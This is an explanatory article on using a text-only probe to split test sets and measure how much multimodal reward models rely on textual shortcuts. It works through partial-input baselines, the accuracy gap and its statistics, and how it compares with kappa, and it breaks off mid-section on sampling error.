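# Splitting test sets with a text-only probe to measure reliance on shortcuts

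## What the split is meant to find out

Researchers split a test set with a text-only probe to check whether an AI model that receives both an image and a text uses the image. They train a second model, the probe, on the text alone. They then sort the test items into those the probe gets right and those it gets wrong, and compare the accuracy of the model under test on each part. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, applied the method to models that score answers to questions about pictures, and named the difference in accuracy Shortcut-Failure Degradation. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, had already split test sets this way for the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, which involves no images.

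### An item that needs no picture

Suppose a photograph shows a woman at the edge of a pond, throwing bread to some ducks. The question is "What is the woman doing?" and there are two answers to choose between:

- A: "She is feeding ducks at the edge of a pond."
- B: "She is reading a newspaper by a pond, and a few bicycles lean against the fence behind her."

Anyone who looks at the photograph sees no newspaper and no bicycles, and so picks A. But a model could also pick A without the photograph, because the question didn't ask about bicycles. If the wrong answer in most of its training examples was the one with extra scenery, then choosing the answer without extra scenery works even without the photograph.

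This item is invented, but the pattern exists in real data. In *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning*, Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2024) built a training set called POVID from about 17,000 existing examples with correct answers. They had GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that reads images, add plausible errors to each answer. One photograph shows two men in a small boat with a television on board, and the rewritten description adds fishing poles. For another, the question is whether a person is standing next to water. The correct answer is yes, but the altered answer puts the person in a snowy field with a few buildings in the distance.

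Li and colleagues concluded that models trained on POVID learn to connect irrelevant description with bad answers. Their evidence for this particular pattern is a case study of one item. When they slightly reworded its two answers, both the model given the image and the model without it stopped scoring the right answer higher.

### Reward models and preference pairs

The duck item is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt, two answers, and a label that marks one answer as better. Developers use such pairs to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and one answer and returns a number. They use this number in place of a human judgement, for instance to train a chatbot or pick the best of several drafts. A multimodal reward model takes an image as part of the prompt.

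The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual training method. The model scores two answers, and the difference between the scores gives the probability that a judge would prefer one answer to the other. Training pushes the preferred answer's score above the rejected one's. Only the difference matters, so a score of 3.1 means nothing by itself.

For that reason, researchers test reward models on how they rank answers. In *RewardBench* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, a pair counts as correct when the model scores the chosen answer higher than the rejected one. Pairwise accuracy is the share of correct pairs. Random guessing gives 50%, and a model can score lower if a pattern it learned in training is reversed in the test data.

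### Shortcuts and partial inputs

The rule about extra scenery is a shortcut, meaning a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not what the task's designers want to test. As a toy example, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network could have used shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller, and it learned position. It did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but no better than guessing once the arrangement changed.

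New pictures from the same source as the training data are in-distribution test data. Pictures from a different source, such as the rearranged stars and moons, are out-of-distribution.

What counts as a shortcut depends on what the designers intended, which Geirhos and colleagues admit is "in the eye of the beholder". A model can also succeed on part of an input without using a trick. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) covers language models that saw only the answer options of multiple-choice questions. Some of their strategies were shallow, but others took skill, such as working out the missing question and then solving it.

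A partial-input baseline is a model that researchers deliberately give only part of the input. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes the main use of such baselines as a check on datasets: if the baseline scores well, the dataset can be solved in ways its makers did not intend. The text-only probe is a partial-input baseline for image tasks. It gets the question and the candidate answers but no picture, and the questions it answers correctly are used to approximate the set that can be answered from the text alone. The full model is the model under test, which gets the whole input.

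### Solvable from text, able to use text, relying on text

Researchers have drawn three different conclusions from partial-input baselines, and the evidence needed for each is different.

Whether a dataset can be solved from its text alone depends on the data, and current image benchmarks often can be, to a large extent. *MMGist* (2026) gave five models the questions without the images and sampled eight responses to each question. Average accuracy was 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, which tests expert knowledge. Some of the correct answers are lucky guesses, since many of the questions are multiple-choice.

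In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) trained a text-only model on the questions of a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. The model had 3 billion parameters, which is tiny by present standards. On held-out questions it beat all the frontier multimodal models in the comparison and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average, a result that luck does not explain.

A model can answer a question from its text alone in more than one way. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, distinguish general knowledge from patterns specific to the test. A model may know roughly how tall refrigerators are, and it may also have learned that the answer to a counting question is usually "2", which is true of more than half the counting questions in VSI-Bench, a benchmark of spatial questions about videos. They write that their own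 text-only probe "audits the data, not a model".

If the training data contains the same textual regularities, a model can learn to use them even though it also receives the images. Brown and colleagues trained a video model further on 10,000 questions made from VSI-Bench's templates. Its score on the benchmark rose by 20.4 points with the video and by nearly as much, 18.8 points, without it. So the model had learned a way of answering that doesn't need the video. It doesn't necessarily answer that way when it has the video, because many questions can be answered from either the visuals or the text, and the score doesn't show which the model used. The same limitation applies to the finding by Asadi and colleagues that four frontier models kept, on average, 70–80% of their accuracy on six benchmarks when the images were removed.

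Whether the model actually uses the text is a causal question. A model relies on a shortcut if the shortcut produces its answer and the answer would change if the cue changed. In the duck example, a model that relies on the scenery rule should switch to B if someone moves the bicycles from B's wording to A's and leaves the photograph alone.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) draw this distinction in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. (NLI is natural language inference, the sentence task mentioned above.) They imagine a person learning a task from examples that contain giveaway clues. The person has to use the clues if part of every example is hidden, but may still learn to do the task properly if shown everything. The researchers also edited the part of the input that a baseline never sees, so that the correct label changed, and models given the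 full input mostly changed their answers to match. They call strong partial-input baselines "agnostic warning signs" because such baselines show that a model might be ignoring part of its input but don't prove that it is.

The split is an attempt to find out, without editing any items, whether a model that might be using shortcuts actually is. Gururangan and colleagues introduced it to find out how far language-inference models were "gaming" the task, and concluded from the drop in accuracy that the models rely heavily on clues left by the people who wrote the sentences. Li and colleagues write that their measure "directly quantifies a model's dependence on text-only shortcuts". In the lay summary posted with their conference paper, they say more bluntly that reward models judge mainly by patterns in the text and ignore what is in the picture.

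The reasoning is that a full model that has learned the same patterns as the probe should fail on items where those patterns point to the wrong answer. A model that works from the picture has no particular reason to fail on the same items. This second part is more doubtful, because an item can be hard for both the probe and the full model for reasons unrelated to a shortcut.

### The procedure

1. Train the probe on the full model's training data, with the images taken out.
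2. Run the probe on a test set from a different source.
3. Put the items it answers correctly into one group, the shortcut-success subset, and the items it answers wrongly into another, the shortcut-fail subset.
4. Run the full model on both groups, with images, and subtract its accuracy on the shortcut-fail subset from its accuracy on the shortcut-success subset. The result is the gap.

The table below illustrates this with ten invented preference pairs. The probe has learned the scenery rule, so it always prefers the answer without the extra detail. In the new test set, the wrong answer contains that detail in only half the pairs. Two full models, A and B, take the same test.

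| Item | Question about the picture | Extra detail is in the | Probe | Subset | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What is the boy holding? | wrong answer | right | success | right | right |
| 2 | How many cups are on the table? | wrong answer | right | success | right | wrong |
| 3 | What colour is the bus? | wrong answer | right | success | right | right |
| 4 | Is the shop open? | wrong answer | right | success | wrong | right |
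| 5 | What is the dog doing? | wrong answer | right | success | right | wrong |
| 6 | Which animal is nearest the gate? | right answer | wrong | fail | wrong | right |
| 7 | What is the cook cutting? | right answer | wrong | fail | right | wrong |
| 8 | Is the road wet? | right answer | wrong | fail | wrong | right |
| 9 | Where is the cat sitting? | right answer | wrong | fail | wrong | wrong |
| 10 | What is on the shelf? | right answer | wrong | fail | right | right |

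Both models get six of the ten pairs right, so their overall accuracy is the same. Model A gets four of the five pairs in the shortcut-success subset (80%) and two of the five in the shortcut-fail subset (40%), a gap of 40 percentage points. Model B gets three of the five in each subset, so its gap is zero. Under the interpretation Li and colleagues propose, Model A relies on the text and Model B does not.

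Even in this tidy case the gap is a statement about groups of items. Model A answered items 7 and 10 correctly although the scenery rule pointed the other way, so something else was at work there. And nothing in the table settles how either model came to its correct answer on item 1, where the picture and the rule agree. (With five items in a subset, one changed answer also moves the accuracy by 20 points. Real test sets are much larger.)

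### Why the test set comes from a new source

If the ten pairs had come from the same source as the training data, the extra detail would nearly always have been in the wrong answer, and there would be almost no items like 6 to 10. A model that uses the picture and a model that uses the scenery rule would then get almost the same items right, so their scores would be almost the same.

POVID comes close to this extreme. Li and colleagues measured 100% accuracy for the full reward model on POVID's held-out test data and 99.5% for the text-only one. The test set has 400 pairs, so the shortcut-fail subset would contain only two. The full model gets every pair right, so there is no accuracy gap between the subsets to measure.

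The problem is less severe when the probe is weaker. Gururangan and colleagues' probe, a classifier, got about 67% of one standard test set right. The remaining third was enough for them to split the test set, even though it came from the same source as the training data.

In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) had found the same problem in visual question answering, where a model answers free-form questions about photographs. Models tended to answer "2" to any question beginning "how many" and "white" to questions about colour. These habits did little harm to accuracy when the training and test questions had the same common answers. So the team regrouped two existing datasets to make the common answers differ between training and test. In one of them, the most frequent answer to "what sport" questions was "tennis" in the training set and "skiing" in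 the test set. Every existing model they tried lost a good deal of accuracy on the regrouped data.

They kept the kind of photograph the same so that the shift was in the answers. In the reward-model study, each new source is a different dataset, with questions from a different collection and labels from a different procedure: GPT-4V ratings in one, injected errors in POVID, and human corrections in the third. A full model trained on one dataset and tested on another therefore faces other changes besides a broken link between the wording and the right answer.

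## Building a model that cannot see the image

The procedure starts by training a probe on the full model's own data without the images. This requires a second training run and access to the training data, and outsiders may have neither. Two easier substitutes are to test the finished full model without the images, or to send the questions without their images to a general-purpose chatbot. Each method gives a list of items that some model got right without the image, but the lists differ because the models draw their correct answers from different sources.

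### Training without the image

Li and colleagues built both the full model and the probe from InternVL2-8B, an open model that takes images and text. They replaced the layer that produces words with one that turns the model's last internal state into a single score. The vision encoder, which converts a picture into numbers that the language part can process, stayed fixed. Training changed the language part, the scoring layer and the connector between the encoder and the language part.

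Both models learn by minimising the Bradley-Terry loss, which goes back to a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. For the full model it is:

L = −average of log σ( r(v, q, a⁺) − r(v, q, a⁻) )

Here v is the image, q the question, a⁺ the preferred answer, a⁻ the rejected answer and r the model's score. The function σ turns the difference in scores into a probability. If the preferred answer scores 2 points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. The loss rises to 0.69 if the scores tie and to 2.13 if the rejected answer scores 2 points higher.

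The probe's loss is the same with the image struck out:

Lₜ = −average of log σ( rₜ(q, a⁺) − rₜ(q, a⁻) )

Both models have the same starting weights, preference pairs and training settings, so any difference in accuracy comes from the image, apart from chance variation between training runs. If the probe were a weaker model, that could also explain part of the difference. In language inference, for example, Gururangan and colleagues' simple classifier got 67.0% using only one of the two sentences, and Feng and colleagues got 70.1% from the same sentence with BERT, a stronger model.

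One obvious thing a probe could learn from the text is the length of the answers. Li and colleagues used three datasets, VLFeedback (with GPT-4V's ratings), POVID and RLHF-V (with human corrections). The preferred answer is the longer one in 67.8% of RLHF-V's training pairs but in only 31.5% of POVID's. Always choosing the longer answer in RLHF-V and the shorter one in POVID would therefore be right roughly two thirds of the time. The probes got 85.5% of held-out pairs right on RLHF-V and 99.5% on POVID. Their accuracy fell only slightly when the researchers removed test pairs so that preferred and rejected answers matched in length, so most of their success must come from subtler patterns than length.

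### Four combinations of training and testing

Li and colleagues also tested models from both kinds of training on both kinds of test. The table gives pairwise accuracy in percent, on held-out data from the same source as the training data. The last column gives the average drop in accuracy from the first row, in percentage points.

| Training | Test | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V | Average drop |
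|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With images | With images | 87.1 | 100.0 | 87.0 | – |
| Text only | Text only | 85.4 | 99.5 | 85.5 | 1.2 |
| Text only | With images | 86.2 | 99.8 | 84.0 | 1.4 |
| With images | Text only | 82.5 | 98.8 | 84.3 | 2.8 |

The first row is the full model in normal use.

The probe in the procedure is the model trained and tested on text alone. It loses 1.5 points on RLHF-V, or six of the 400 test pairs. In these datasets, then, a model can pick out the preferred answer from the text alone almost as often as from the text and image together.

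When the text-trained probe gets images at test time, its accuracy rises by 0.8 points on VLFeedback and falls by 1.5 on RLHF-V. Adding images makes little difference to a scoring rule learned from text, even though InternVL2 could already read images before the reward training.

The last row shows that the full model, which had the images throughout training, still ranks 98.8% of POVID's pairs correctly without them. A model that could judge an answer only by comparing it with the image would score close to 50%, so the full model must have learned textual patterns too. The table doesn't show whether it uses them when the image is present.

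Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, explain why training with images doesn't prevent this. Take a model that predicts an answer A from a question Q and an image V. The lowest average loss it can reach is H(A|Q,V), the uncertainty that remains about the answer given both the question and the image. A model that ignores the image can get down to H(A|Q), the uncertainty that remains given the question alone. The difference is:

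H(A|Q) − H(A|Q,V) = I(A;V|Q)

The term on the right is the information the image adds about the answer once the question is known. If it is close to zero, a model that ignores the image has almost the lowest possible loss, and training it on more data of the same kind does little to make it use the image. The proof covers models that predict answers directly. Li and colleagues interpret the losses of their reward models the same way, assuming that training has brought those losses close to the minimum.

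### Removing the image from a finished model

The last row of the table is also an example of the other probe, which is the full model with its image removed at test time. This probe needs no second training run, and it tests what this particular model has learned from text. But a low score is hard to interpret. The text may not give the answer away, or the model may do badly because it was never trained on inputs without an image.

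Ahmed and colleagues point out that the usual training loss doesn't depend on what a model does when the image is missing, since the training data contains no such cases. They suppose that, without an image, the model averages over the images that would normally go with the question, and so answers roughly as if it had the most likely one. Asked about the colour of a bus, it would give the usual colour of buses in its training pictures. This is an assumption in their argument, although it fits the finding by Asadi and colleagues that chatbots often describe missing images in detail.

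On some benchmarks, removing the image lowers scores far more than it did for the reward models. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models on three benchmarks, including POPE, which asks whether a named object is in the picture. Without the image, all seven dropped to near chance. A question like "Is there a baseball glove in the picture?" gives a model much less text to work with than a preference pair, which contains two full answers. Still, scores near chance don't rule out patterns in the text that a model trained on the text alone might find.

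How the image is removed also matters. When Lan and colleagues blacked out part of the image or mixed in random noise, most models stayed well above chance, so damaging an image is a poor substitute for removing it. They also gave the models an "unknown" option. Six of the seven never chose it when there was no image, but two of those six chose it about 80% of the time when the image was heavily noised.

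Some models can't run without an image. *HumanVQA* (2026) gave eight such models a plain grey picture and the others only the question and options. Across all the models, accuracy was 49–60% under these conditions and 57–94% with the real images. A model may respond differently to a grey picture than to no image, even though the picture contains no information about the scene.

### Asking a chatbot

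Researchers usually can't retrain a commercial chatbot, but they can send it the question without the picture. The result then depends on what they tell it about the missing image.

Asadi and colleagues tested this with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on three benchmarks: MicroVQA (microscopy), MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) and MMMU-Pro (academic subjects). In one condition, they used the normal prompt but left out the image without saying so. GPT-5.1 answered about 44% of the questions correctly on each of the first two benchmarks and 48% on MMMU-Pro. In the other condition, they added that "the image has been removed for this question" and told the model to make its best guess and give its reason. Accuracy fell on all three benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, the model did better without the warning in 23 of the 30 subject categories, worse in five and the same in two.

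They suggest that a model acting as if the image were there uses hidden patterns in the benchmark that it doesn't use when openly guessing. They call this explanation inferential, and the experiment doesn't rule out others. The normal prompt told GPT-5.1 to answer from an image and named the benchmark. The added sentences contradicted part of that prompt and asked for a written reason. In a separate test with Google's Gemini-3-Pro, naming the benchmark alone raised accuracy without images on both benchmarks they tried.

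A prompt can also avoid mentioning anything the model doesn't have. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) deleted the withheld input from the message and any mention of it from the task description. Neither this wording, the misleading one nor the open request for a guess is an obvious default. If someone used such answers to split a test set, a change of wording could move items from one subset to the other, even though the items and the full model stayed the same.

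Chatbots may also give no answer. Ahmed and colleagues put 4,751 questions to five models without the images. GPT-5.5 returned an empty reply to 79% of them, though it also did so for 38% with the image, and the researchers had capped the length of the output. On average, the models reported that the image was missing for 49% of the questions about text in photographs, but for almost none of those about microscopy. If a refusal counts as a wrong answer, the item goes into the shortcut-fail subset even though nothing in the text pointed to the wrong answer. A reward model avoids this problem because it always returns two scores to compare.

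Pooling several chatbots creates the opposite problem. If an item counts as solvable from text when at least one model gets it right, five models guessing at random among four options would make 76% of items count as solvable. On the multiple-choice questions in Ahmed and colleagues' collection, the real models' share was 61%, below the 70% expected from random guessing, so it is no evidence that the text gives the answers away. Lucky guesses are unlikely on open-ended questions other than yes/no ones, and there the share was 17.5%.

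### Learned patterns, general knowledge and leaked questions

The split is meant to catch patterns that the full model could have learned from its training set. But a model that answers correctly without the image, and not by luck, may instead have used general knowledge, worked out the answer from the question, or been trained on web pages that included the test question.

For *Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations* (2026), the company DatologyAI ran 27 models without images on a collection of 33 datasets. The team sorted the questions that models could solve blind into three kinds, each with an example:

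- World knowledge: how many stages there are in a mosquito's development (four).
- Visual stereotypes: what colour the toilet is (white).
- Symbolic reasoning: how many times someone writes the digit 2 when writing the numbers from 1 to 30 (13).

Of these, only the toilet question looks much like a shortcut, because a model that always answers "white" will be wrong about a green toilet. Counting the digits solves the digit problem as stated, and the picture would add nothing. Yet a prompted probe puts both items in the shortcut-success subset.

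*MMGist* attributes the high text-only accuracies on AI2D and MMMU partly to wording that leaves only one plausible option and partly to general knowledge. The percentages don't show how much each contributes. Test questions from any public benchmark may also have leaked into training data, and Asadi and colleagues suspect this is one reason naming the benchmark helped.

One way to find patterns specific to a dataset is to train a probe on it, as Asadi and colleagues did with their text-only model for chest X-rays. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 100,000 of the benchmark's roughly 573,000 public training questions. Qwen2.5 came out about nine months before the benchmark, so leaked test questions are unlikely to explain the probe's success.

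The radiologists were hard to beat. In *ReXVQA* (2025), which introduced the benchmark, the best radiologist scored 77%, and MedGemma, a medical model that sees the X-rays, scored 83%. Prompting chatbots makes the text seem much less informative. The five chatbots that Ahmed and colleagues tested on a sample of the same benchmark averaged 61% without the X-rays and 74% with them. The comparison is only rough because these figures come from different models and different sets of questions.

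Even here, some of the success may rest on medical knowledge that Qwen2.5 already had. To separate that knowledge from what a model learns from the test set, Brown and colleagues score the same model before and after training. They divide a test set into five parts, train a text-only model on four, score it on the fifth, and repeat so that every question is scored by a model that did not train on it. The table shows the results for Qwen2-7B. For multiple-choice questions, the score is the average probability the model gives the right option.

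| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

The questions in VSI-Bench and CV-Bench come from templates, and training on some of them helps a great deal with the rest. Training hardly helps on MMMU, although GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, answers 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions there without the image. Brown and colleagues conclude that blind success on MMMU comes mostly from knowledge acquired earlier. A test without training can miss this difference between benchmarks. The model scored 24.2 on MMStar and 25.5 on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions before training, and 29.5 and 39.1 after it.

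The exact gains depend on the scoring method. The gain on MMMU is 5.4 points when measured as plain accuracy. A small gain doesn't rule out patterns that a stronger model would find, and no text-only probe can detect a pattern that involves the image.

For the split, however, the probe should be trained on the full model's own training data, as Li and colleagues did. A probe trained on parts of the test set would pick up patterns in the new test data, which the full model never had a chance to learn. Using the full model's training data also isolates learned patterns better than prompting a chatbot, whose correct answers reflect whatever it has absorbed from any source.

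The isolation is incomplete, because the probe also inherits InternVL2's general knowledge and whatever it learned from any test questions in its training data. Brown and colleagues' subtraction can't be applied directly, because the scoring layer is new and its scores are meaningless before training. One could instead prompt the original InternVL2 to choose between the two answers without the image, and count how many of the probe's correct answers it also gets right.

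Starting the probe and the full model from the same weights also prevents the split from partly reflecting the peculiarities of some other base model. Brown and colleagues found that their ranking of questions by how easily a blind model answers them changed substantially when they switched base models.

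## Computing the gap and what its size depends on

After the split, every test item has two marks, one for whether the probe got it right and one for whether the full model did. The gap depends only on how many items have each combination of marks. Here are the counts for an invented test set of 400 preference pairs:

| | Full model right | Full model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe right (shortcut-success subset) | 204 | 36 | 240 |
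| Probe wrong (shortcut-fail subset) | 72 | 88 | 160 |
| Total | 276 | 124 | 400 |

Four proportions follow from the counts:

- p, the probe's accuracy, is 240/400 = 0.60.
- a, the full model's accuracy, is 276/400 = 0.69.
- s, the full model's accuracy on the shortcut-success subset, is 204/240 = 0.85.
- f, its accuracy on the shortcut-fail subset, is 72/160 = 0.45.

The gap is s − f = 0.40, or 40 percentage points, close to the average of 39.5 that Li and colleagues measured on test sets from new sources.

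The full model's overall accuracy is the average of s and f, weighted by the sizes of the two subsets:

a = ps + (1 − p)f

Here that gives 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.69. Many other combinations of s and f also give 0.69, including s = f = 0.69, so the two models' overall accuracies don't determine the gap.

### The gap as a regression slope

Let T be 1 on items the probe gets right and 0 on the others, and let M be the same for the full model. The covariance of T and M is the share of items both models get right, minus the share they would both get right if their successes were unrelated:

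Cov(T, M) = ps − pa

Replacing a with ps + (1 − p)f and collecting terms gives:

Cov(T, M) = p(1 − p)(s − f)

and therefore:

gap = s − f = Cov(T, M) / p(1 − p)

In the example, both models are right on 204 of the 400 pairs, or 0.51. If their successes were unrelated, the share would be 0.60 × 0.69 = 0.414. The difference, 0.096, is the covariance. Dividing it by 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 again gives a gap of 0.40.

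The denominator p(1 − p) is the variance of T, and the slope of a regression line is the covariance divided by the predictor's variance. So the gap is the slope from regressing the full model's correctness on the probe's. As a measure of association, it shows that the full model does better where the probe does better, but not why.

The slope also depends on which model's answers split the test set. If the full model's answers split it instead, the probe's accuracy is 204/276 = 74% on the items the full model gets right and 36/124 = 29% on the others, a gap of 45 points from the same four counts. The correlation between the two sets of marks, called phi, is the same either way, and in the example it is 0.42. *Factoring a 2 x 2 contingency table* shows that phi is a rescaled version of either gap.

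The gap measures association, not agreement. If two models are each right on 95% of items and their errors are unrelated, they will be both right or both wrong on 90.5% of items, but the gap will be zero. *Better to be in agreement than in bad company*, a review of such statistics, explains that tests of agreement compare the number of items on which two judges agree with the number on which they disagree, while tests of association compare products of cells. The gap uses those products too: (204 × 88 − 36 × 72) / (240 × 160) = 0.40.

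### A model that copies the probe

The gap equals the share of answers that come from the shortcut if two assumptions hold. The first is that the full model gives the same answer as the probe on a randomly chosen share L of the items. The second is that on the rest, the full model is right with probability c, whether or not the probe is right. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, use a similar copying model to compare the errors of image classifiers with those of people.

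A preference pair has only two options, so copying a right choice always gives a right answer and copying a wrong choice always gives a wrong one. On the shortcut-success subset, the full model is right whenever it copies and on a share c of the items it judges for itself. On the shortcut-fail subset, it can be right only when it judges for itself:

s = L + (1 − L)c

f = (1 − L)c

gap = s − f = L

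The example fits L = 0.4 and c = 0.75. Then s = 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.85 and f = 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45. The overall accuracy is 0.69, and the gap is 40 points. Because c cancels in the subtraction, better judgement on the items that the model doesn't copy does not change the gap. If c rises to 0.9, s becomes 0.94 and f becomes 0.54, so the gap is still 40 points.

This reading needs the independence assumption. If the full model's own accuracy is c₁ on the shortcut-success subset and c₂ on the shortcut-fail subset, the gap becomes:

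gap = L + (1 − L)(c₁ − c₂)

A model that never copies (L = 0) can then have a gap of 40 points if its own judgement is right on 85% of one subset and 45% of the other. This could happen if some items are hard for both models or have wrong labels. The four counts would be the same as before.

The formula has three unknowns, and the test supplies only s and f. With s = 0.85 and f = 0.45, any copying share from 0 to 55% fits the counts:

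| Copying share L | Own accuracy where the probe is right | Own accuracy where the probe is wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85% | 45% | 40 points |
| 20% | 81% | 56% | 40 points |
| 40% | 75% | 75% | 40 points |
| 55% | 67% | 100% | 40 points |

The upper limit comes from the shortcut-fail subset, where the full model is right on 45% of the items and can't have copied any of those answers. In the last row, the model is more accurate, when it isn't copying, on the items the probe gets wrong, so the gap understates how much it copies. Even this range assumes that the model copies equally often in both subsets.

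The gap also depends on how many items contain a cue the probe can use. Suppose only half of the test pairs contain one, and the results on that half match the example. On the other half, the probe guesses at random, and the full model answers without copying and is 75% accurate. The random guesses split those pairs evenly between the two subsets. This brings s and f closer together, so the gap for the whole test set is about 19 points. The full model still copies on 40% of the pairs with a cue, but these are only 20% of all pairs. A small gap may therefore mean that the shortcut rarely applies in the new test set, even if the model uses it whenever it applies.

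### The largest gap the accuracies allow

The two overall accuracies limit how large the gap can be. The gap is largest when as many of the full model's right answers as possible fall in the shortcut-success subset.

If a is at least p, the full model has enough right answers to fill that subset, so s can reach 1. The remaining a − p then fall in the shortcut-fail subset, where f = (a − p)/(1 − p). If a is less than p, all the right answers fit in the shortcut-success subset, so f is 0 and s is a/p. The ceiling is therefore:

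largest gap = (1 − a)/(1 − p) if a ≥ p

largest gap = a/p if a < p

At p = 0.6 and a = 0.69, the largest possible gap is 0.31/0.40, or 77.5 points. If the full model's accuracy rises to 0.90, the largest possible gap falls to 25 points. The table gives the largest possible gap, in percentage points, for some other combinations of p and a.

| Probe's accuracy | Full model 60% | Full model 70% | Full model 80% | Full model 90% |
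|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80 | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| 60% | 100 | 75 | 50 | 25 |
| 80% | 75 | 87.5 | 100 | 50 |

A gap of 100 points is possible only when the model and the probe have the same accuracy, so gaps at different model accuracies are not directly comparable. If the probe is right 60% of the time, a model with 90% accuracy and a gap of 25 points makes all its errors on examples the probe gets wrong. A model with 69% accuracy and the same gap makes many of its errors on examples the probe gets right.

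Under the copying model, the ceiling can be read as a limit on copying. The probe is wrong on 40% of the items, so a model that copied it on more than a quarter of the items would fall below 90% accuracy. A smaller gap at higher accuracy would then mean less copying.

Without that model, a smaller gap is harder to interpret. If further training halves the full model's errors in each subset of the 400-pair example, s rises from 0.85 to 0.925, f rises from 0.45 to 0.725, and the gap falls from 40 points to 20. But the model is still 3.7 times as likely to err where the probe fails as where it succeeds. It may be copying less, or it may have improved on everything, including items that are hard for reasons unrelated to the text.

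### Comparison with error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a different measure for a similar problem. They wanted to know whether image classifiers and people make their errors on the same pictures, which would be a sign that they recognise objects in similar ways. Their measure, error consistency, starts from the observed overlap, meaning the share of items that two judges both get right or both get wrong. It compares this with the overlap expected if their errors were unrelated:

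expected overlap = pa + (1 − p)(1 − a)

Error consistency is Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960 for agreement between two raters, applied to these marks:

kappa = (observed overlap − expected overlap) / (1 − expected overlap)

In the 400-pair example, the observed overlap is (204 + 88)/400 = 0.73 and the expected overlap is 0.538, so kappa is (0.73 − 0.538)/(1 − 0.538), or about 0.42. A kappa of 0 means no more overlap than the accuracies alone would produce, and 1 means the two judges succeed and fail on the same items.

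*Beyond accuracy* gives an idea of typical kappa values. On pictures that combine the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, pairs of people had an average kappa of 0.33. The image classifiers ResNet-50 and CORnet-S had a kappa of 0.71 with each other but only about 0.07 with people. Geirhos and colleagues treat similar errors as necessary but not sufficient for concluding that two judges use the same strategy, and the same caution applies to the gap.

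Kappa and the gap have the same covariance at their core. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, a comparison of 45 vision models with people, show that the observed overlap exceeds the expected overlap by exactly twice the covariance:

kappa = 2 Cov(T, M) / (1 − expected overlap)

Both measures are therefore zero when the two models' errors are unrelated, whatever their accuracies. The gap's denominator depends only on the probe's accuracy, while kappa's depends on both models' accuracies, since 1 − expected overlap is how often two unrelated models would disagree. So kappa corrects for the full model's accuracy as well as the probe's, and swapping the two models doesn't change it. The two measures are equal when the probe is right on exactly half the items or when both models are equally accurate.

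Under the copying model, Klein and colleagues prove that kappa equals the copying share when the two accuracies are equal. Otherwise, kappa is the copying share multiplied by a factor that depends on how much the accuracies differ. With the probe treated as the model copied from, dividing kappa by that factor gives the gap, so the gap measures the copying share more directly than kappa does.

Another advantage of the gap is that it depends less than kappa on how many items fall in each subset. If a random half of the shortcut-success subset is removed, s and f stay about the same, and so does the gap. Kappa falls from 0.42 to 0.38, although neither model has changed.

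Kappa's correction doesn't remove the ceiling. Geirhos and colleagues write that kappa "corrects for accuracy but is not independent from it", and show that the observed overlap can't exceed 1 minus the difference between the accuracies. At p = 0.6, raising a from 0.69 to 0.90 lowers the largest possible kappa from 0.81 to 0.29.

Dividing the gap by its ceiling gives Loevinger's H, which can rank two models in the opposite order from the gap itself. Suppose the 400-pair example describes model C, and model D has 90% accuracy, with s = 0.98 and f = 0.78 under the same probe.

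| Measure | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 69% | 90% |
| Gap | 40 points | 20 points |
| Phi | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Kappa | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Gap as a share of its ceiling | 52% | 80% |

By the first three measures, model D's successes overlap less with the probe's than model C's do. By the last measure, they overlap more, because nearly all of model D's few errors are on items the probe also gets wrong. Both rankings are valid, since the gap indicates how many answers the shortcut could affect and the last row shows where the remaining errors are.

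*A comparison of 71 binary similarity coefficients* found that how strongly such statistics correlate with each other depends on the base rates, which here are the two accuracies. The correlation between phi and Loevinger's H was 0.69 when one base rate was 10% and the other 50%, but 0.32 when both were 10%.

None of these rescalings corrects for difficulty that the two models share. Athreya and Malladi describe kappa as a measure of whether the items that are hard for people are also hard for a model. *HumanVQA* checks for shared difficulty by shuffling each model's right and wrong answers among items that people found about equally difficult. If the overlap is greater in the real data than in the shuffled data, overall difficulty doesn't fully explain it. The same could be done for the gap, given a measure of difficulty that comes from neither the probe nor the full model.

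### Sampling error and subset size

A different sample of test items would give a somewhat different gap. If the items are independent and the split is fixed, the standard error of the gap is:

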